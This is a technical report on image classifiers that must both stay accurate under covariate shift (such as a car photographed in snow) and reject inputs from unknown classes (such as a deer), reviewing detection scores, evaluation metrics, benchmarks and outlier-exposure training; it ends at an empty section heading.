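# Handling covariate shift and out-of-distribution detection in one method

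## The two kinds of shift and the combined task

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples, and its developers usually test it on similar pictures. The pictures it receives in deployment are rarely so similar, because conditions change and objects appear that aren't on the list. Researchers have mostly treated these as two separate problems: keeping a classifier accurate when conditions change, and making it withhold a prediction when an object belongs to none of its classes. This report covers methods that attempt both in a single learner.

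Suppose a road-scene classifier is trained on sunny streets to recognize cars, trucks and buses. If it then receives an image of a car half buried in snow, it should still label it "car". If it receives an image of a deer on the road, none of its three labels fits, so it should decline to classify the image and let a person or a more cautious routine take over. Because both images look unlike the training set, a system that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will reject the snowy car, and one that tolerates unfamiliar looks may label the deer "car".

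### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The snowy car is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change (noise, weather, style, camera) while the classes and their meaning stay the same. The deer is an example of semantic shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance of classes not included in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. It supposes that every image has semantic attributes, which determine its class, and covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the class. This gives four cases for the road camera: a car in sun, a car in snow, a deer in sun and a deer in snow. The classifier should label the car correctly in both conditions and reject the deer in both. Which attributes are semantic depends on the label list rather than the pixels,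 so for a weather classifier, snow would be a class.

There is a stricter definition of covariate shift, and it is narrower than what most papers mean. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey, require that

$$P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

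The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a pale, low-contrast shape in the sunny training set was nearly always a white van, but in winter the same shape is just as often a car under snow. The probability of each label given the input has then changed, so the winter images are not strictly a covariate shift, though almost everyone working on robustness would call them one. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) point out in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* that most theory assumes new inputs fall inside the range of the training inputs, whereas popular benchmarks, such as those that pair photographs with sketches, break that assumption and rely on an intuitive sense that a drawn chair is still a chair.

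The formal definitions of semantic shift are also inconsistent. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which would include the white van. Others define it as a change in $P(Y)$, which would include a winter with more trucks but no new classes. That last case is called label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same. Below, covariate shift has the loose sense, and semantic shift means only new classes.

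### Two research traditions and one overloaded word

Most work on covariate shift is called domain adaptation, where the learner has some data from the new conditions, or domain generalisation, where it has none. Work on new classes is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or open-set recognition. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of OOD detection, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) called the two efforts complementary, observed that existing work pursued them independently, and wanted a model to do both when both shifts occur. The division has persisted, and a more recent review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), still leaves domain adaptation and generalisation outside its scope.

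Tamang and colleagues mainly call for handling the two shifts together. They argue that separating them is useful in theory but too simple for practice, since one drive can bring both bad weather and an unfamiliar road sign. They ask for common definitions, benchmarks and metrics, and for methods that adapt without getting worse at detection. Their formula for the combined goal slightly understates how hard this is, because it adds the classifier that minimises the covariate risk to the classifier that minimises the semantic risk. A single classifier $f$ has to minimise the sum $R_{\text{cov}}(f) + R_{\text{sem}}(f)$, and the best $f$ for one term may do poorly on the other.

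The split has also left the term "OOD" with two meanings. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found agreement that an input from a new class is OOD, but not on how to treat covariate-shifted images, which some papers dropped from the test set and others counted as OOD. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) restricts its task to images that differ in meaning from the training classes. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), by contrast, includes changes of scanner protocol or patient group among the things to detect. Researchers dispute whether a system should flag such inputs, and the answer depends on the application. A paper can therefore report "OOD accuracy" and "OOD detection" side by side for two sets of images that don't overlap.

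A known class is one that appears in the training labels, and an unknown class is one that does not. The snowy car is a shifted known-class input, which some papers call "covariate OOD" and others "covariate-shifted ID" (ID for in-distribution). Unless otherwise noted, OOD detection here means deciding whether an input belongs to an unknown class.

### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one,

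$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the class with the largest value becomes the prediction. To reject anything, the system needs a further number, the OOD score, and a threshold to compare it with. Two common scores come straight from the logits, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain in their overview of the standard recipes. One is the largest softmax probability, where a low value is suspicious. The other is the energy,

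$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

where a high value is suspicious. Papers differ over the sign: *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), for instance, writes its rule so that the system accepts an input when the score is at or above the threshold.

Some invented logits show how this can go wrong on the road.

| Input | Logits (car, truck, bus) | Largest softmax probability | Energy | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
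| Car in sun | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | −6.02 | car |
| Car in snow | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | −3.41 | car |
| Deer | 3.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | −3.62 | reject |

The predicted class is "car" in every row. The snowy car looks more suspicious than the deer on both scores, so no threshold on either score can accept the car and reject the deer.

The numbers are made up, but the failure is plausible. Li and colleagues argue that training a network only to tell cars from trucks need not teach it the features that distinguish a dog from both. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training classes. The dogs' features lay among those of the cats, so the detector ranked a dog as more suspicious than a known-class image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would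 give 50%.

### Measuring both halves

Accuracy on shifted inputs is the share of shifted inputs from known classes, here the snowy cars, trucks and buses, that the model classifies correctly. It doesn't measure how the model handles deer, which are not a known class.

The usual measure of detection is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random unknown-class input gets a higher out-of-distribution score than a random known-class input. FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. It is the share of unknown-class inputs that are also accepted, so lower is better. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite for detectors, describes AUROC as independent of the threshold and FPR95 as performance at one specific threshold.

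Neither number measures classification accuracy, so a system could separate vehicles from deer perfectly and still call every snowy car a bus. Both numbers also depend on which known-class inputs the tester includes. If the tester sets the 95% threshold using only sunny images, FPR95 can look excellent even when the system rejects most of the snowy cars. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore includes a second, "full-spectrum" test, in which the system should accept shifted known-class images.

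*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* counts flagging covariate shift as a success, and its results show how much this choice matters. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of familiar ImageNet objects, energy reached an AUROC of 87.0 (out of 100), against 80.5 for the largest softmax probability. On the easier of two splits of new ImageNet classes, energy scored 79.8 and the softmax probability 80.2. Energy is the better detector by the paper's criterion, but the same results favour the softmax probability for the combined task, because energy's whole advantage comes from flagging renditions of known objects as out-of-distribution.

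Evaluating the combined task takes a measure that falls when either half fails. The H-score is the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy $a$ and the share $r$ of unknown-class inputs rejected:

$$H = \frac{2ar}{a + r}.$$

The H-score is the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and the rejection rate, so it penalises imbalance between them. A system with 80% known-class accuracy and 50% rejection has the same ordinary average, 65, as a system with 65% of each, but its H-score is 61.5 rather than 65. A system that rejects everything has an average of 50 and an H-score of zero.

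That penalty is not always the right choice, though. Suppose only 5% of the road camera's inputs belong to unknown classes. The 80/50 system then makes the right decision on 78.5% of all inputs and the 65/65 system on 65%, yet the H-score is higher for the 65/65 system. That ranking may be sound if missing a deer is much worse than missing a car, but it needs to be justified. The H-score also measures performance at a single threshold, so tuning that threshold on test data can inflate a paper's results.

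OSCR, the open-set classification rate, does not depend on a single threshold. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, use it in their experiments and credit it to Dhamija and colleagues (2018). At each threshold, one computes the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts. Plotting the first against the second over all thresholds gives a curve, and papers commonly report the area under it. If a system separates known from unknown inputs perfectly but labels only 60% of the known ones correctly, its AUROC is 1 and its area under the OSCR curve is 0.6.

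*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes another joint measure, outlier-aware accuracy, which counts a rejection as correct when the image is shifted and the classifier would have got it wrong. For example, if the network would have labelled a snowy car as a bus, rejecting the image counts as a success. Known-class accuracy in the H-score counts the same rejection as an error. Either convention is defensible (a driver may prefer a refusal to a wrong label), but results under one cannot be converted into results under the other.

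### What data the learner may use

Methods for the combined task differ most in the data they assume, and a comparison between them means little without that information.

| Data available | Usual names | In the road example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | OOD detection, open-set recognition; with new conditions at test time, open-set domain generalisation | Labelled sunny streets, perhaps from several cities |
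| Source data and auxiliary outliers | Outlier exposure | Also a stock of pictures containing no car, truck or bus |
| Source data and unlabelled target data | Open-set domain adaptation, learning from wild data | Also unlabelled winter footage, vehicles and deer together |
| A trained model and the test stream | Open-set test-time adaptation | Winter frames as they arrive, with no labels |

The names are less dependable than the left-hand column. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of detection, describe open-set recognition as a field that discourages extra training data by design, while Chaudhari and colleagues say the learner has unlabelled target data in that setting. Garg and colleagues distinguish open-set domain adaptation from OOD detection by whether the method has unlabelled data containing the new class, which only adaptation methods have.

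A learner can use unlabelled winter footage to detect a new group of images, measure its size and locate it relative to the training classes, but it can't identify what the group is.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose that 30% of the target images form a cluster well away from anything in the training set. The cluster could be cars in snow, a known class in new conditions, for which the right output is "car", or it could be deer, an unknown class that should be rejected. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both cases. A person could tell the cases apart at a glance, but only because they already know about snow and deer, whereas the learner is assumed to have only the two data sets.

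The algorithm must therefore behave identically in both worlds. If it rejects a share $r$ of the cluster, its error over the whole target set is at least $0.30\,r$ in the snow world, where every rejection is a mistake, and at least $0.30\,(1-r)$ in the deer world, where every acceptance is a mistake. These bounds add up to 0.30, so the error is at least 15% in at least one of the worlds. No algorithm can guarantee a lower error in the worse world than tossing a coin for each image in the cluster. Even a million more unlabelled images would not help, because they would be the same in both worlds.

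The developers also can't use those images to check which world they are in. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the target data is identifiable only if the source data and the unlabelled inputs together determine the target labels. They don't here, because a learner that accepts the cluster as cars could be right about every image in it or wrong about every one, and the unlabelled images are compatible with both.

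Formal versions of the argument reach more pessimistic conclusions. Garg and colleagues write that open-set adaptation is "guesswork" without assumptions about how the known classes shift and how the new class relates to them. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are distributions on which its expected error is at least 0.5, even though a perfect classifier exists. (The arithmetic above gives the same lower bound if the ambiguous cluster is the entire target set.) Their result holds even under strong positivity, a condition that requires a region of the input space where the new class never appears and the known classes do not overlap. This condition is enough when only the class proportions change, but not when the appearance of the known classes can change too.

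Overlap between known and unknown inputs is a different obstacle. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that detection is not learnable in general when the two distributions overlap, and that learnability can fail even when they don't. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) is a follow-up that also analyzes the overlap case. The snow and deer worlds, however, contain no overlap. In each world the cluster is either entirely known or entirely unknown, and the only difficulty is that the data are not enough to tell which.

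What would settle it? *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) sorts the assumptions in its corner of the literature into families. Some methods take the class proportions as given, some require inputs that cannot belong to the new class, and some need only the weaker condition that no class is a disguised mixture of the others with something else. All of this is for label shift, where each known class keeps its appearance. There the logic is subtraction. If $p_t(x)$ is the density of target images, $p_s(x \mid j)$ the density of known class $j$ in the source data, and $\pi_j$ its share of the target data, then the new class is whatever remains:

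$$p_t(x \mid \text{new}) = \frac{p_t(x) - \sum_j \pi_j\, p_s(x \mid j)}{\pi_{\text{new}}}.$$

When the proportions are known, this subtraction is exact, but it gives the wrong answer for the road camera. Snow changes how cars look, so the snowy cars are part of what remains after the subtraction, and the method treats them as a new class.

Chaudhari and colleagues allow the appearance of known classes to change, within limits. They assume that some classifier available to the learner separates the new class from the known ones without error, and that every known-class input in the target data comes from a region that the source data also cover. A cluster outside that region must then be a new class rather than a known class whose appearance has changed. The coverage assumption fits, and their guarantee applies, if the training set contained a few snowy streets and deployment brings many.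 If the training set contained none, the assumption doesn't fit, and a method that relies on it will reject every snowy car.

The same test applies to any other source of information. Training with auxiliary pictures of animals makes rejection more likely, which helps if the real unknowns resemble those animals. If the training streets come from several climates, acceptance becomes more likely, which helps when the next change is of a kind already present in those streets. A model pre-trained on captioned photographs adds associations between images and words such as "deer" and "snow". Each of these sources can reduce the error on the cluster to zero when it suits the place of deployment. When it doesn't, the learner makes the wrong choice and the error is the full 30%, twice that of a coin flip.

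## Scores that accept shifted known classes and reject unknown ones

The least invasive way to attempt the combined task is to change only the OOD score, not the classifier. The scores in this section stay fixed in deployment, unlike DART and similar scores, which adapt during use. They are easy to add to a trained network, but they can't correct its labels. If the network labels a snowy car "bus", even a perfect score can only be used to accept the wrong label or reject the image.

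### Full-spectrum detection

In a 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues introduced the full-spectrum test, in which the system should accept shifted images of known classes. They also split the unknown classes into "near" ones, which resemble the training images, and "far" ones, which look very different.

Three benchmarks test whether a network accepts shifted images of known classes and rejects unknown ones. In DIGITS, the network learns handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It should accept postal digits and photographed house numbers, and reject letters (notMNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST), whose images share MNIST's plain backgrounds. In OBJECTS, it learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and should accept corrupted copies of those photographs and ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In COVID, it learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one image bank.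 It should accept chest X-rays from two other sources and reject bone X-rays and CT scans.

### How the SEM score works

The same paper proposes a score called SEM. Let $x$ be the features that the network computes for an image, and suppose they consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

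A high value means "accept". No layer of the network outputs $x_s$ by itself, but one can estimate both terms on the right.

SEM computes the style term from the network's first layer, which turns the image into a stack of filtered maps. It takes the mean and standard deviation of each map, which capture properties such as contrast and texture but not where things are in the image. For $p(x)$, it uses the features from the last layer before the logits, compressed to 50 dimensions if there are more. It then fits a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities) to each set of features over the training images, with three components for style and one per class for the final features. At test time, it computes both log densities and subtracts.

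Here are some invented values for the road camera:

| Input | $\log p(x_s)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | $\log p(x)$ | SEM | SEM if the final features ignore style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in sun | −2 | −3 | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Car in snow | −2 | −12 | −14 | −2 | 10 |
| Deer in sun | −10 | −3 | −13 | −10 | −7 |
| Deer in snow | −10 | −12 | −22 | −10 | 2 |

The plain density $\log p(x)$ ranks the snowy car below the sunny deer, and SEM corrects this. The last column shows that the correction can go too far. If the network has already learned to ignore snow, the final features contain no style penalty to cancel, so subtracting one raises the scores of images with unusual styles and ranks the snowy deer above the sunny car.

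Even when the cancellation is exact, SEM relies on an assumption about deployment. Suppose known and unknown inputs there share the same style density $q(x_n)$, the unknown classes have semantic density $u(x_s)$, and $\pi_u$ and $\pi_k$ are the shares of unknown and known inputs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_u\, u(x_s)\, q(x_n)}{\pi_k\, p(x_s)\, q(x_n)} = \frac{\pi_u}{\pi_k} \cdot \frac{u(x_s)}{p(x_s)}.$$

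The style density cancels whatever its form, so snow makes no difference, and SEM gives the right ranking if $u$ is roughly flat. But if deer mostly appear at dusk and cars at noon, the light is evidence of which one an image shows, and SEM does not use it.

Before computing the SEM score, Yang and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier for ten epochs, using blends of training images as artificial examples of unusual style. This makes the style statistics of ordinary images more compact and pushes those of the blends away. On DIGITS, the fine-tuning raised the AUROC for near unknown classes from 83.03 to 88.47, while ordinary classification training alone raised it to 86.55.

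### How far standard scores fall

The largest softmax probability separated MNIST digits from notMNIST letters with an AUROC of 88.77 when MNIST was the only dataset to accept. The AUROC fell to 32.54 when Yang and colleagues added postal digits and house numbers to the data to accept. With FashionMNIST as the data to reject, it fell from 99.44 to 39.71.

An AUROC over a mixed set is a weighted average. If a share $s$ of the known-class test images is shifted,

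$$A_{\text{full}} = (1-s)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,A_{\text{shifted}}.$$

In DIGITS, 35,330 of the 45,330 known-class images are shifted, so $s$ is 0.78 and the 32.54 implies an $A_{\text{shifted}}$ of about 17. This means the score rated a letter as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a shifted digit only about one time in six. Drops aren't comparable across benchmarks because they depend on $s$.

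Style alone was nearly enough to solve the old test, which had no shifted images. A score based only on $p(x_n)$ reached 99.79 on notMNIST, even though the first layer's statistics contain very little information about which symbol an image shows.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction.

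| Benchmark | Largest softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 36.12 | 31.56 | 69.76 | 88.47 |
| OBJECTS | 71.55 | 65.91 | 72.50 | 75.73 |
| COVID | 21.70 | 45.47 | 79.96 | 97.24 |

SEM has the best score in every row, but these results support its central idea less than they appear to. On DIGITS, the density of the final features scores 87.28 without style correction, so the correction adds only about one point, though it adds more for far unknown classes, raising the score from 60.80 to 69.73. On OBJECTS, SEM's FPR95 for near unknown classes is 86.77% and energy's is 82.71%, so neither is of much use at that threshold. SEM also accepts 99.70% of MNIST digits there. This may be because the correction is too large for images with a very unusual style, but that is a guess, since the paper tests SEM's components only on DIGITS. The COVID result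 is striking, but its shifted set has only 375 images, all from infected patients.

A small network trained only on MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers, but the paper's detection metrics still count it as correct when SEM accepts those images.

*OpenOOD v1.5* repeated the test on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. It took shifted images from ImageNet-C (corruptions such as blur and noise), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of photographs). When these images were included, most detectors' AUROC on near unknown classes fell by more than ten points. For the detector that uses the largest softmax probability as its score, it fell from 76.02 to 60.79. If about half of the known-class images are shifted, the formula above gives an AUROC of about 46 on the shifted images alone, slightly worse than guessing.

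The detection score of MOS, which trains the network with a two-level hierarchy of classes, fell least, from 72.85 to 66.17. This is an advantage in the full-spectrum test, although MOS starts from a lower score and is less accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 72.81% against 76.18% for standard training.

Training on altered copies of the images helped more. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each image, DeepAugment distorts images with a second network, PixMix mixes in complex patterns such as fractals, and StyleAugment repaints images in other styles. The benchmark combined each method with several scores, including SHE, which compares an input's features with patterns stored from the training images.

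| Training | Softmax probability, near | SHE, near | SHE, far | Known-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.79 | 61.21 | 83.04 | 54.35 |
| AugMix | 63.14 | 69.66 | 83.06 | 57.46 |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 | 68.27 | 78.85 | 57.82 |
| PixMix | 62.51 | 65.02 | 77.03 | 57.27 |
| StyleAugment | 62.09 | 66.64 | 82.64 | 55.44 |

AugMix with SHE had the best full-spectrum AUROC for near unknown classes, and AugMix also raised accuracy, which is encouraging for the combined task. The benchmark paper's suggested explanation is that varied training images make the network rely less on incidental patterns that can also appear in images of unknown classes. That doesn't explain why most of the augmentations made SHE worse on far unknown classes. The augmentations also require retraining the network, so the largest gains in the test did not come from changing the score alone.

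The benchmark also included larger pre-trained models. A linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, beat an ImageNet-trained network of the same size in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions, did better on far unknown classes but gave mixed results on near ones. These results call for some caution because the pre-training data may have contained the "unknown" classes.

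### What the scores respond to

Full-spectrum tests show that detectors confuse covariate shift with semantic shift, but the unknown-class images in these tests often come from different sources than the training images, so they also differ in style. *ImageNet-OOD* tries to isolate semantic shift with 31,807 images from 637 classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. Because the images were collected in the same way, their style should differ very little.

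The researchers spent most of their effort making sure the classes were new. They removed every class that contains, or is contained in, a known class ("frozen dessert" includes the known class "ice cream"). They removed all organisms because these are classified inconsistently in the hierarchy. They also dropped classes that a broad reading of the labels might cover. For example, a network trained only on dogs and vehicles might learn to separate animals from vehicles, which would make it unclear whether a cat is new. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another 6 reviewing images, to avoid pairs like violin and viola that people can't reliably tell apart in a photograph.

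They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. In every column of the table below, the detector should reject the ImageNet-OOD images. The columns differ in which known-class images it should accept. ViM combines features with logits, and ASH-B simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | Corruptions | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
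| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |

On ordinary images the newer scores have no real advantage over the softmax probability, and on shifted images they are worse. ASH-B did 5.5 points better than softmax on OpenImage-O, a dataset of unknown classes from a different source, but most or all of that lead may have come from differences in image style.

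To check whether renditions were flagged simply because they are further from the training set, the researchers grouped images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by their distance to the nearest ImageNet picture, using features from a separate network. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (a score that clips extreme activations) still flagged renditions more readily than new classes. In another test, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, all the scores ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the softmax probability ranked it above 95.3% of those images, but ViM ranked it above only 61.6%.

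They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so every AUROC should be near 50. The AUROC was near 50 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. This shows that image statistics alone can change the scores, but not how much they contribute to a trained network's error. The matched distances are better evidence for that. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so it can't measure how well a detector handles a new dog breed or the deer on the road.

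### What should the system reject?

All of these results count the rejection of a rendition or a snowy car as an error. Not everyone accepts that.

The argument for accepting every shifted input from a known class is that it still has a correct label, which a person would give. *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that a human annotator sorting dogs from cars wouldn't mark a blurry dog as unknown, and that rejecting it cancels any robustness the classifier has. Li and colleagues add that researchers design networks and augmentations to keep predictions unchanged under harmless alterations, so using those predictions to detect such alterations works against the design.

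Accepting every known-class image is a problem when the classifier often mislabels them. On the enlarged ImageNet test, the standard network labelled 54.35% of known-class images correctly, so a detector that accepted all of them would pass on a wrong label for nearly half. Supporters can reply that the fault lies in the classifier, which should be fixed. That seems right as a research goal, but it doesn't help someone who has to deploy the present classifier.

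A model-specific criterion avoids this problem by counting an input as in-distribution if the given model classifies it correctly, and as OOD otherwise. Unknown-class inputs are always OOD because none of the model's labels is right for them, while a snowy car is OOD only if the model misclassifies it. *ImageNet-OOD* attributes this criterion to several works, including Averly and Chao's *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

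The measured performance of a score depends heavily on which known-class images the detector is supposed to accept. With renditions as the known-class images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown ones, the softmax probability has an AUROC of 48.0 if the detector should accept every rendition, and 76.1 if it should accept only those the network classifies correctly. Much of the apparent over-rejection is therefore rejection of images that the network would have mislabelled.

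Which score is better can also depend on whether the goal is to find new classes or to find errors. On ordinary ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit is 0.7 points better than the softmax probability at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding errors. The researchers traced this to misclassified images of known classes, which the largest logit ranks as more familiar than the softmax probability does, while being no better at ranking new classes as unfamiliar.

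But a detector can score perfectly under this criterion while the system performs badly. For example, if a classifier labels every snowy car "bus" and the detector rejects them all, the detector gets full marks even though the system never recognizes a car in snow. Retraining the classifier also changes which inputs the detector should reject, so detectors paired with different classifiers face different tests. Reporting OSCR alongside would expose the failure on snowy cars, but it wouldn't help a team that wants to collect examples of new classes, because the detector would still reject misclassified cars along with deer and other new classes.

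Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, want a detector to flag some inputs even though their class is known. Their main example is a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign, trained on images without ink marks or colour charts. They count test images with these artefacts as OOD. They exclude the usual changes of hospital or device, which a system can look up in the image metadata. The metadata does not record ink, and the classifier's accuracy falls by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink.

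A lesion under ink is still malignant or benign, which is a reason not to reject the image. In a hundred images with purple ink, the classifier makes about 20 more errors than usual, and rejecting all hundred also discards the correct answers. The model-specific criterion would reject only the errors, but someone has to find them first. Anthony and colleagues point to earlier work in which artefacts produced predictions as confident as those on ordinary images, and a confidence score will miss errors of that kind. Rejecting the whole group is reasonable where a dermatologist can look at the rejected images and a missed melanoma would do serious harm, but not for a road camera that operates in snow all winter.

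Their main finding, which also complicates their own position, is that most of the 40 detection methods they tested did better on artefacts that resemble what the classifier looks at. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close in colour to a lesion, than for black ink. When the artefact's colour was unlike a lesion's, methods based on internal features lost 7.1 points on average and confidence-based methods lost 1.5. Recolouring the charts in the same photographs gave a similar gap, so differences between the photographs can't explain it.

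The gap probably arises because Mahalanobis distance discounts directions in which the training features vary a lot, and differences in artefact colour tend to lie along those directions. The same discount that lets the detector tolerate lesions of many shades also makes black ink harder to detect. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap, but finding those directions required examples of the artefacts. The researchers also considered whether the gap merely reflects good generalisation, and found only a weak correlation (0.39) between the loss of accuracy and detection across ink colours. With only four colours, this is thin evidence against that explanation. The similar gaps in some detectors entirely separate from the classifier are stronger evidence.

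### Whether such scores can detect unknown classes at all

Li and colleagues reject the other positions' shared premise that a classifier's features or logits can reveal whether an input is OOD. A feature-based score measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training images, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is uncertain which known label applies. Neither score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

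A network can be uncertain about images of known classes and confident about images of unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so the network is rightly uncertain about them, and logit-based scores separate them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network is as confident on striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as it is on known images, and detection is no better than chance. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was above 60%.

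To test features, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both known and unknown inputs, as a stand-in for the best possible detector. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear detector might separate inputs that a linear one can't. Their second result is more convincing, because it shows that the useful features depend on the unknown classes. On networks trained on ImageNet, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average when they kept only the feature directions that suited a given set of unknown classes. Those directions made detection worse on other sets, so a developer who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear can't choose them in advance.

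Modelling the density of the known inputs doesn't avoid the problem. In their example, known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true known density gives −2 and 2 the same score, and the AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left ranks inputs by value, with higher values more suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.921. The more accurate model of the known data is the worse detector because detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and the known density lacks the numerator.

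The best reply is that a score can assume a distribution for unknown inputs. SEM in effect uses the style density $p(x_n)$ in place of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, which is correct if unknown inputs share the style of known ones and are spread evenly over everything else. Li and colleagues are right that nothing in the training data supports this assumption, but it may hold well enough in a given deployment, and an AUROC near 80 on ImageNet-OOD is still useful.

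The most natural way to use data to supply the missing half is to add an "anything else" class and train on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain on a broad set of outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on shifted known-class images by more than ten points.

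## Why training a detector can lower accuracy on shifted inputs

That drop in accuracy comes from outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The method trains the network to be uncertain about auxiliary outliers, which are additional training images from outside the known classes. These needn't show the unknown classes seen in deployment. Developers of the road camera could use pictures of furniture as outliers and hope that the network also becomes uncertain about deer.

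### Two ways to train on outliers

For a classifier with $K$ known classes, the usual form of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(\tilde{x})\Big].$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives the right class $y$ a high probability. The second term reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Adding the second term is often called entropy regularisation, because a uniform prediction has the highest possible entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread).

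*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) replaces the second term with one that acts on the energy. It fine-tunes a trained classifier with two margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(\tilde{x}))^2\big].$$

With typical margins, a known-class image adds to the loss if its energy is above −25, and an outlier adds to it if its energy is below −7. The aim is to leave a wide gap between their energies for the threshold.

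Neither loss is computed on shifted images, so any harm to accuracy on the snowy cars is a side effect. The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the harm extends beyond artificial noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with and without an outlier set called TIN-597. The outliers lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and also on CINIC-10 and STL-10, two other photo datasets that share classes with CIFAR-10. (The test left out STL-10's "monkey" class, which CIFAR-10 lacks.) Training on TIN-597 didn't improve the detection of MNIST digits, which look nothing like the TIN-597 images. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between generalisation and detection.

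### The sensitive-robust theorem

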